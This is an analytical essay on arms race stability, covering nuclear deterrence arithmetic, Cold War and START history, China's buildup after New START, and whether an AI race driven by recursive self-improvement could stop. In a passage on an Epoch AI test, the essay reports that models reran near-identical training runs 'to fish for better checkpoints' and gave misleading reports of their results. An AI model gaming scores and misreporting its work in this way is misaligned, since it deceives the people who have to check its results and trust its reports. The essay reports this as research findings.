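A state may also stop building warheads because it has enough. Suppose a government believes it can deter any attack if 100 of its warheads would reach their targets in retaliation. If a share *s* of its warheads would survive a first strike and a share *t* of the survivors would get past the enemy's defenses, it needs 100/(*s* × *t*) warheads. If half would survive and all of those would get through, it needs 200.

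The size of the rival's arsenal doesn't appear in this formula. If the rival goes from 1,000 warheads to 2,000 but can't find any more submarines to aim them at, *s* stays the same and 200 is still enough. The government has to watch its rival's ability to destroy or block its forces. A defense that stops half of the surviving warheads raises the requirement to 400. If the rival also learns to destroy 90 percent of the force before launch, the requirement rises to 2,000.

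Fearon uses North Korea to show that a small nuclear arsenal is sometimes enough to deter a much stronger country. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and before nuclear weapons it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Now the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, can't safely invade it as long as some North Korean weapons would survive. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent, and extra warheads don't make a government care more.

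However, a government can stop at 100 warheads, without matching its rival's numbers, only if it just wants to deter attacks on itself. A government that wants to destroy its rival's missiles before launch needs more warheads whenever the rival adds silos. One that has promised to defend distant allies may worry that nobody will believe it would risk its own cities for theirs, and may seek superiority to make the promise more believable. These aims have kept arsenals well above what retaliation alone requires.

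### Whether AI has a stopping point

If China trains a better AI model, the United States can't cancel it by spending money at home, as it might build interceptors against missiles, but it can try to cancel particular uses of the model. The cost-exchange ratio therefore has to be worked out for each use. In land warfare, Fearon guesses that AI will favor the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. In cyberwarfare, he thinks the balance is unclear, because a system that finds ways into an enemy's network can also find holes in one's own. These ratios may also change quickly, because the price of a given AI capability is falling fast.

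It is even harder to say how much AI would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing before arguing against it. The case is that large numbers of AGI systems could do most or all human work and greatly speed up research, and that the resulting economic and technological lead would become a military one. That lead might become a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority for one actor to dominate the world. On this view, more capability always helps, especially once AI systems speed up research on their successors, and a government that is behind can never safely stop.

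Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring such domination. They also point out that if it doesn't, the losers remain independent and may catch up in time, so losing is much less frightening.

There are reasons to expect the military value of better AI to level off, at least in particular tasks. A commander with 100 missiles and software that picks the right target 90 percent of the time would gain only ten hits from perfect software. To get more hits after that, the commander would need more missiles. Better AI might help design a cheaper missile, but making it would still require a factory.

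Fearon emphasizes this gap between having an idea and using it. A brilliant design for a drone swarm needs production lines, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which is as much a political problem as a technical one. He also cites theorems in economics showing that no voting procedure can meet certain modest standards of fairness and honesty. These theorems seem less relevant, because they only rule out a perfect way of combining people's preferences, and a government could adopt AI much faster than its rivals with a very imperfect one.

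Nuclear deterrence limits the value of a lead more strongly. Even if AI made the American economy ten times larger than China's, the United States would still risk losing cities by trying to conquer China. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first doesn't promise the kind of military advantage that would justify panic or very dangerous policies.

Fearon's argument applies to national survival, but states compete over much else. He notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. A somewhat better system may decide who wins such contests, and it is hard to say how capable a system would be enough for either side. Companies will also keep improving their models as long as customers pay for them. A government with a secure nuclear force may be able to lose the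 AI race and survive, but that gives it little reason to stop competing.

### Could AI reopen the nuclear balance?

Even this limited reassurance depends on nuclear forces staying secure. In the formula above, AI could lower *s* by finding submarines or disabling the systems used to order them to fire, and it could lower *t* by improving missile defenses. Either change would leave a government that has enough warheads today with too few.

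To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. If each attempt independently had a 99 percent chance of success, the attacker would have about a 90 percent chance of destroying all its targets if there were ten, but only about a 13 percent chance if there were 200. Small forces are therefore much easier to disarm than large, scattered ones.

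In reality the attempts wouldn't be independent. A sensor that can find one submarine may find them all, or a flaw in the sensor may make it miss them all. Fearon replies that the attacker couldn't know which to expect, because nobody can test such an attack under real conditions. Simulations would rest on guesses about the enemy, and a more intelligent machine would still lack the information to replace those guesses.

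The defender can also make the search harder by using decoys and choosing patrol routes at random, so that no computer can predict them. Random routes wouldn't help a submarine that enemy sensors could track continuously, however, so a great deal depends on how well future sensors can detect submarines underwater. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships and submarines.

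Fearon also draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because some general mathematical versions of protein folding are also intractable, yet AI predicts the shapes of real proteins very well. Geist's stronger point is that an enemy, unlike a protein, can respond by adding decoys.

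An attack on command systems would try to block the order to retaliate. Fearon proposes isolating these systems more rigorously from outside networks and using strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He adds that disabling communications would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. His confidence here is partly a hunch, and the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges on a network with no internet connection, shows that isolation can fail. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who operate the system, though he thinks a world with such an AI would have even bigger problems.

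Perfect missile defense looks least likely of the three. Better software could help tell warheads from decoys, but it can't keep a satellite in low orbit above one spot, which is why Golden Dome's space layer is so large. An attacker could also use hypersonic missiles that change course at random. If no missiles could get through, it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the other country or release underwater drones near that country's ports.

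Because of these countermeasures, AI is very unlikely to give a government high confidence that it could disarm a large, well-hidden force in a first strike. But some countermeasures are alarming. A bomb hidden in a rival's city, for example, could go off by accident, and its discovery could start a war. Fearon accepts that if AI weakened today's forces, the effort to restore them could be expensive and dangerous. AI could therefore restart the nuclear arms race even if it never made a first strike feasible.

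Fear of AI might be enough to make a government build more warheads. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government can't inspect its rival's best model to confirm that the model can't find submarines. If the government guesses that *s* might fall from 50 to 10 percent, it would need five times as many warheads under the formula.

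The biggest weakness in Fearon's case may be how long some countermeasures take. A new class of submarine can take more than a decade to design and build, while AI capabilities can change greatly within a year. A government that expected its forces to become vulnerable before new submarines were ready would have to rely on quicker measures, such as adding decoys, dispersing its mobile launchers or preparing to fire as soon as it detected an attack.

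## What the Cold War record shows about the theory

If the theory of arms race stability is right, governments should build more nuclear weapons when they fear for their nuclear forces and be able to stop when those forces are secure. The Cold War offers fairly good evidence that frightened governments build, but it is much less clear that secure governments stop. The hardest case for the theory is the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

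### Khrushchev's reaction

Before 1962 Khrushchev had settled for a small force of long-range nuclear weapons. By the time of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had at least nine times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union, according to an estimate David Yost cites in *Strategic Stability in the Cold War* (2011). After Khrushchev learned of the American first-strike plan in 1962, he sent missiles to Cuba and authorized a major buildup of long-range forces. Acton thinks fear for the survival of Soviet forces was important in the decision to authorize the buildup too, because their vulnerability had been a serious handicap in the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

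By 1962, Khrushchev had lived with American superiority for years, but the news about the first-strike plan gave him a reason to think American leaders might use it. So a count of vulnerable weapons may be a poor guide to whether a state will build more weapons, unless one also knows what its leaders think the other side intends. This is hard to establish in the Soviet case because, as Yost cautions, scholars have much better records of American decisions than of Soviet ones.

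The kinds of weapons states buy also fit the theory. Acton points out that every nuclear-armed state has missile submarines, missiles on road vehicles, or both. Mobile missiles have generally been less accurate than missiles in silos and have carried smaller payloads. A government that accepts these drawbacks is presumably worried about losing its missiles in an attack.

### The buildup that continued

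In the 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, set a standard for sufficient nuclear forces: after absorbing a surprise attack, the United States should still be able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Two of his officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, expected the Soviet Union to want a similar ability and to react whenever the United States threatened that ability. The corollary, which the critic William Van Cleave later called "inaction-inaction," was that if the United States left the Soviet deterrent alone, the Soviet Union would not need to build further.

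The ABM Treaty looked like a good test of the theory. It left American cities open to retaliation, so many American officials expected it to remove any reason for the Soviet Union to add land-based missiles. Instead, Soviet land-based forces grew dramatically during the 1970s. The Soviet Union also spent heavily on air defenses, civil defense and shelters for its leaders, none of which the treaty limited. By the CIA's estimate, Soviet strategic defenses in 1974 would have cost almost eight times what the United States spent on its own.

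American restraint also failed to bring about Soviet restraint in biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the US program in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own program until it employed tens of thousands of people.

Yost concludes that the theory failed to account for Soviet behavior. In his view, its supporters reduced the superpowers to two interchangeable countries, A and B, and never asked what Soviet leaders wanted. He draws on interviews that John Hines and colleagues conducted with former Soviet officers and officials. Hines's team found that these men had thought the nuclear balance inherently unstable and believed only Soviet superiority could make it stable. The team also found that bureaucracies and powerful individuals drove much of what the Soviet Union bought, with little regard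 for American choices.

Acton accepts that the buildup had several causes but denies that it refutes the theory. He argues that a secure second strike was necessary but not sufficient for the Soviet Union to stop building. American analysts who forgot that states have other reasons to build were bound to be disappointed. He thinks a fairer test is whether states start building when they fear their forces are vulnerable, as the Soviet Union did in 1962.

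This defense is reasonable, but it makes the theory much less useful to policymakers. An official who hopes to end a race by making the rival feel safe learns only that the race probably won't end unless the rival feels safe. The theory also risks becoming circular. Khrushchev's forces were vulnerable before 1962, yet he did not rush to build more, so the theory must depend on whether leaders feel vulnerable. If the only evidence that they feel vulnerable is that they build, the claim can't be disproved. Testing it requires separate evidence of fear, such as internal studies or war plans.

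### How safe Soviet planners felt

Evidence from the 1970s complicates the dispute because it shows that Soviet planners were not confident their missiles would survive. Cameron writes that Soviet researchers began to worry in the late 1960s that American missiles with multiple warheads could destroy Soviet silos. One of them, Yuri Mozzhorin, told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that only a guaranteed ability to retaliate would deter an attack. From 1974 the Soviet Union put its new missiles in much stronger silos. In 1979 American analysts thought that as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles would survive a US first strike, but the true figure was about 300 and likely to fall.

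Three hundred missiles could still have devastated the United States. But Soviet leaders also worried that Washington might be able to win a nuclear war or coerce them in a crisis. Part of the Soviet buildup therefore seems to have come from insecurity, as the theory would predict.

American fears about Soviet intentions were also exaggerated. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) used Soviet archival documents to show that Soviet missiles were less accurate than US analysts believed and could not have carried out a successful first strike. The documents also strongly suggest that Moscow never tried to acquire this ability and planned for retaliation. Those plans are hard to reconcile with a drive for superiority, though the missiles' poor accuracy doesn't prove that Moscow wanted them to be inaccurate. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with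 Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* provides more evidence against such a drive. It reports that a Soviet Defense Ministry study concluded in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

The American fear still had large effects. Podvig attributes the US buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to the sense of vulnerability that Soviet deployments created. New American missiles then gave the Soviet Union more reason to worry about its silos, and it renewed its effort to build mobile missiles. This looks much like the chain of responses in the Office of Technology Assessment's definition, but the responses took years.

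### Wohlstetter's challenge

Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable, doubted that there was a race at all. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he disputed the popular idea that American officials kept exaggerating Soviet plans, built too much in response, and so led both sides to build more. He compared the forecasts that US defense secretaries had published in the 1960s with the missiles the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steeply since the early 1960s. If officials had been overreacting to exaggerated threats, the forecasts should have been too high and spending should have risen.

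Yost thinks Wohlstetter showed that simple action-reaction models don't describe the U.S.-Soviet competition. That seems right for a model in which both budgets keep climbing, but one of several good replies is that the result depends on the years studied. In the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist, and a study that included those years would find that the United States seriously overestimated Soviet missile forces.

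Spending is also a poor measure of competition in weapon quality, such as the American move to multiple warheads, which was partly a response to Soviet work on missile defense. Finally, a government that underestimates its rival may react late. The large American response to the Soviet buildup came after Wohlstetter's article.

### Whose weapons were destabilizing?

Cameron finds that in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which led to a treaty in 1991, the United States used the language of stability to limit Soviet strengths and protect its own. If arms control had followed the theory, negotiators would have cut whatever most threatened either side's ability to retaliate.

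The two arsenals relied mainly on different weapons. In 1980 the United States estimated that the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and 20 percent on submarines. The American figures were 24 percent on land and 50 percent on submarines, with the rest on bombers. If a treaty had halved only the warheads on land-based missiles, the Soviet Union would have lost 37.5 percent of its total and the United States only 12 percent. The rule would have been identical for both sides, but the Soviet Union would have had to rebuild its forces around other weapons.

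President Reagan argued for concentrating on land-based missiles because they were fast, accurate and vulnerable, so a government might feel it had to fire them first. This is good theory, but it leaves out that the United States was also making its submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, and that the treaty allowed it to continue. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stated the aim frankly in a private meeting with Reagan: "We want to affect their force structure."

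The American position on mobile missiles is even harder to explain by a concern for stability. Mobile missiles are difficult to destroy, so under the theory they should be stabilizing, yet the United States initially proposed to ban them. Its public reason was that their numbers were hard to verify. In private, officials admitted that mobile missiles were potentially much more survivable, and complained that the United States had "no ability to effectively target" the Soviet ones.

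The final treaty required the Soviet Union to halve its heavy missiles, from 308 to 154. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its rules undercounted the weapons that bombers could carry. An American B-52 that could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles counted as carrying ten, and a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it held. By a Soviet estimate, the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400. The Soviet Union won the right to keep mobile missiles, but it had to base them in small areas, which made them easier to count and also easier to find.

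Kerry Kartchner, an earlier historian of the talks whom Yost follows, saw the treaty as a compromise that preserved Soviet dominance in first-strike weapons. Cameron, who draws on declassified American records and Soviet papers, counts three of the five main disputes as American wins and a fourth as a compromise that favored Washington. He concludes that ideas about stability had little independent influence, and that the United States got its way because it could hold out longer than a Soviet government whose economy was failing.

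Cameron's evidence about the bargaining is persuasive, but a self-interested proposal can still make both sides safer. The Soviet heavy missile was threatening and vulnerable to attack, a dangerous combination in a crisis. Some experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted to rely on it less anyway.

Mikhail Gorbachev's reasoning offers some support for the claim that secure states can stop racing. In 1987 he told his colleagues that nobody would attack the Soviet Union, because the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. He therefore cared little about small advantages in particular weapons, although he complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". Greater safety for Soviet silos can't easily explain why he was readier than Brezhnev to cut arms, because American missiles had become more accurate since Brezhnev's time. Gorbachev believed that he already had enough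 weapons, and he badly needed to spend less.

### China and the end of New START

China's record is hard to reconcile with the theory. For decades it built slowly, even though its small nuclear force was much more exposed than the Soviet one. Its buildup has since sped up. In 2021 independent researchers studying satellite images found roughly 300 new missile silos under construction. China now has more than 600 warheads, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000.

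China's silos give an attacker several hundred more targets, so they could protect its ability to retaliate even if some are empty. They could also hold missiles for a much larger force, perhaps to match the superpowers or to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. If China mainly wants to protect its ability to retaliate, it should slow its buildup once it trusts that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. With China at 600 warheads, it is too early to tell which aim explains the buildup.

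China's growth has also complicated arms control between the United States and Russia. New START, which limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. In the February podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in which neither Washington nor Moscow would do anything drastic for six months.

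The six months passed without a new treaty. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the expiry, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a Russian state media report. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

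On November 19 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way talks on nuclear reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals.

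Warhead counts are a particularly bad basis for agreement among three rivals. If each insisted on having as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of arsenals could satisfy them all. But all three could have forces that would survive an attack, so a stable arrangement is possible if each wants only to be able to retaliate.

The end of New START will eventually help to show whether the treaty was holding down the American and Russian arsenals or whether neither government wanted to build more. Ten months after it ended, it is too early to tell. Either side could add stored warheads to its existing missiles fairly quickly, but without inspections outsiders might not notice, and new missiles and submarines take years to build.

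### What carries over to a new technology

Mueller argues that stability with AI depends on what leaders believe, and this also fits the American reaction to Soviet missiles in the 1970s. Anyone predicting how a rival will react to a new technology should therefore ask what the rival's planners fear the technology could do, as well as what it can do.

Even if a government can remove that fear, it shouldn't count on its rival to stop. Gorbachev believed his country was safe, but he also urgently needed money. In a competition over a technology that earns money, that need could push a rival to keep going.

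The START record also suggests working out what each side would lose under a proposed limit before asking whether the limit is stabilizing. For instance, the country with the most computing power would lose the most under a cap on the total computing power of AI data centers, so its rival would have a strong incentive to call large data centers destabilizing. The cap could still be a good idea, but the rival would be more believable if it also offered to limit something in which it was ahead.

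Timing is the part of the Cold War record that applies least well to AI. Nuclear rivals often needed years to see a new force and respond to it. A government that expects a technology to change within months may start building based on a forecast instead of waiting to see what its rival has built.

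## Recursive improvement and the reward for being first

Many forecasts of rapid change in AI rely on recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A country that was slightly ahead when the explosion began might end up far ahead, so a government that expects an explosion has a reason to race.

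This reasoning has reached Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of such races. The case for racing has five steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research. This is false if AI helps only with tasks that were not holding research back.
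2. The speedup compounds, because better systems do better research. This is false if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or if research runs short of computing power.
3. The leader's advantage therefore grows. This is false if the compounding is weak, or if the follower can copy the leader's work.
4. The leader can turn its advantage into military or political power. This is false if adopting AI takes longer than the lead lasts, or if rivals can protect themselves.
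5. Each state must therefore be first. This doesn't follow if a state can live with coming second, or if the winner might lose control of its own system.

A government might give each of the first four steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. It would then put the chance of all four at about 24 percent. It might still race, because a one-in-four chance that a rival will dominate the world is frightening.

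### When a small lead grows

In a simple model of this compounding, a country's AI capability, *A*, grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^b. The constant *k* stands for inputs such as computing power and staff, which stay fixed. The exponent *b* measures how much present capability speeds up further progress. If *b* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If *b* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed.

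If two countries follow the same path but one starts slightly later, the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed time after the leader. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, however, shrinks toward 1 if *b* is below 1, stays constant if *b* is 1, and grows if *b* is above 1.

With *b* = 2 and *k* = 1, a leader whose capability is 1 at time 0 has a capability of 1/(1 − *t*) at time *t*, and a follower 0.1 time units behind has 1/(1.1 − *t*). The table compares this case with two slower ones that have the same starting level for the leader and the same delay.

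| Time | Leader's capability (*b* = 2) | Follower's capability (*b* = 2) | Ratio if *b* = 2 | Ratio if *b* = 1 | Ratio if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 | 1.11 | 1.07 |

If one time unit is ten years, the follower is always a year behind. With *b* = 2, the leader takes nine years to become twice as capable as the follower, and only about eleven more months to become eleven times as capable. The formula makes the leader's capability infinite at time 1, so the model must break down before then.

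Rivals may also differ in *k*. Suppose the follower starts level with the leader but has only half its *k*, perhaps because it has fewer chips. With *b* = 2, the follower's capability at time 0.9 is 1.8, compared with the leader's 10. This gap is much wider than the one a year's head start produced by the same date. So a government that believes in strong recursive improvement should worry at least as much about computing power as about who currently has the best model.

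### How much AI research AI can do

AI already does most of the coding at the leading companies. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that most people he meets at these companies now code entirely through AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

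When coding gets faster, research speeds up by less. If half of a project's time goes to coding and half to choosing and running experiments, making the coding eight times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends largely on whether it can also choose experiments well, so that researchers need fewer of them.

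In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, such as training language models and choosing their training data. They compared 20 models with 24 human experts, with at least two experts per problem. The model or expert only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system did all the coding. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for 40 hours. A model that needed 20 hours to reach a score that the best expert reached in 40 received a rating of 2.

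Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The best models' ratings doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

However, the quality of the models' final solutions, compared with the best expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The rapid trend is the fall in the computing power the models need to reach a given result. That is valuable when chips are scarce, but it doesn't mean AI is making discoveries four times as often every six months.

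Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the problems may have been too small for anyone to invent much. The problems also came with a clear scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four problems, the ratings of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

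*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the technique.

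Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, a practice Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still couldn't fully match the human method.

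This test covered only one invention, and Epoch chose one that had worked. Most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too, so a fairer test would give several human teams the same budget and count how many succeed. The misleading reports are a bigger problem for the speedup, because if a person has to check every result, adding more AI researchers also adds more work for people.

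AI also seems weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. But any such result goes out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the evaluation group METR, concluded in November that the abilities AI research depends on are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

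### Could better software be enough?

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and people, *b* has to be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a product of three quantities, which also has to be above 1:

- how strongly AI algorithms improve when research effort grows,
- how strongly research effort grows when AI becomes more capable,
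- how strongly capability grows when algorithms become more efficient.

They set the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, based on an index of general AI capability. For progress driven by AI alone not to slow down, the product of the three must be at least 1, so the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would then have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the real figure has been about 9 percent. That makes the product about 0.6, so progress driven by AI alone would gradually slow down.

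Estimates of how much AI raises productivity are very rough. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a multiple of about 4 for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Jaffe and Sherburn argue that the estimate also leaves out how an AI that chooses better experiments gets more out of each chip. They calculate that if AI did all the research and their trend held at the leading companies, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress would sustain itself under at most half of those assumptions.

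Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. The model's estimate of the chance that improving research judgment alone would produce an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The results depend on the assumption that a trend measured on one chip, with quick and clear scores, also holds for research that uses many thousands of chips.

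The shortage of chips is also the main reason to doubt an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million new AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger data centers take longer to build, which may make it harder to get enough computing power for experiments.

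How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often model the speed of research as (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *C* is computing power, *L* is research labor, and both equal 1 today. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and labor becomes unlimited while computing power stays at 1, the labor term disappears and the speed can't exceed 2^5, or 32 times today's. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a cap of about 30 for this case.

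Such a cap would prevent an endless explosion, but it could still leave a follower too far behind to catch up. If both countries were working at 30 times today's speed, a six-month lead would equal 15 years of progress at today's pace. The ratio between them might stop growing but still be very large. Evidence that *b* will eventually fall to 1 or below is therefore only partly reassuring, because the leader's advantage also depends on how fast progress is by then.

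Research may also be hard to divide up. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. Hiring every engineer in the world wouldn't achieve this in ten minutes, because they would have to try changes, see what happened and try again. Some AI experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers could waste much of their effort duplicating each other's work.

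Trammell still expects automated research to greatly speed up progress. If the tools for dividing work improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the explosion happens as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or growth may settle at a higher but steady rate. In the last case, *b* is effectively 1, and the leader's relative advantage stops growing.

Nobody knows which case is right. Economists have tried to measure how well labor can replace computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize and that experiments are the best way to get better data. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much more slowly the teams with less of it progress.

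### Why a wide gap can end a race

The prize in this race is first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching a capability before a rival does. In a standard economic model of contests, rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize, and the loser doesn't get its money back. The value of the prize is the difference between winning and losing, so a government's fear of being dominated counts as much as its hope of dominating.

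Suppose the prize is worth $400 billion to each of two countries. If they are equally good at AI research, each one's chance of winning is its share of total spending. When both choose their best response to the other, each spends a quarter of the prize, or $100 billion. Doubling the prize doubles what each spends, but each still has a 50 percent chance of winning.

Now suppose the leader's research is nine times as effective per dollar. If the leader's dollar counts *h* times as much as the follower's, each country spends *h*/(1 + *h*)² of the prize. With *h* = 9 this is 9 percent, so both cut their spending to $36 billion. The follower has only a 10 percent chance of winning, worth $40 billion, so its expected profit is $4 billion. If it also had to spend $10 billion on new data centers before it could compete, it would do better to give up. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

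A leader may find it very hard to end the race by getting far ahead if the follower thinks its own survival is at stake. The United States had nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, but the Soviet Union kept building more. In the model, a follower with the same ninefold disadvantage would spend $108 billion if the prize were $1.2 trillion instead of $400 billion. That is more than evenly matched rivals would each spend on the smaller prize.

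The follower could also try to slow the leader down. If sabotage cut the leader's advantage from ninefold to threefold, the follower's expected profit would rise from $4 billion to $25 billion, before counting the cost of any retaliation. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect that a state that can't keep pace may try to disrupt its rival's work, especially if it thinks the rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage.

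Recursive improvement makes timing important. If *b* is above 1, a follower that is slightly behind today can expect to be far behind later, so its best chance of winning is now. The leader knows this, so it also has a reason to spend heavily now. Even countries that expect the race to end early may therefore compete fiercely at the start. A belief in strong recursive improvement is most dangerous to arms race stability when rivals are close and neither is sure that it will lose.

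### From better AI to lasting power

The AI capabilities that grow fastest may not be the most useful in war. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Progress on narrow problems might accelerate sharply because an AI can quickly check whether a change makes training cheaper, whereas it can't check a plan for invading an island that way. A country could then have a huge lead in AI research but only a modest one in military planning.

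Putting AI to use also takes time. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Benchmarks can be misleading because they favor tasks that are easy to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on the test's grading scale.

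Armies take longer to adopt AI than offices do, because they also need new equipment and training. But some uses of AI need little of either. A country that already has hackers can give them a better model the day it is ready. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that a short lead would transform a whole military, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would matter in a cyberattack.

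Rivals will also respond to a leader's progress. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to increase military capability extremely quickly, because during a gradual rise other states could build their own systems and keep up. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Rivals that saw such a leap coming would have strong reason to interfere before it arrived, so the belief in a decisive advantage that makes a race look necessary also makes it more dangerous to lead.

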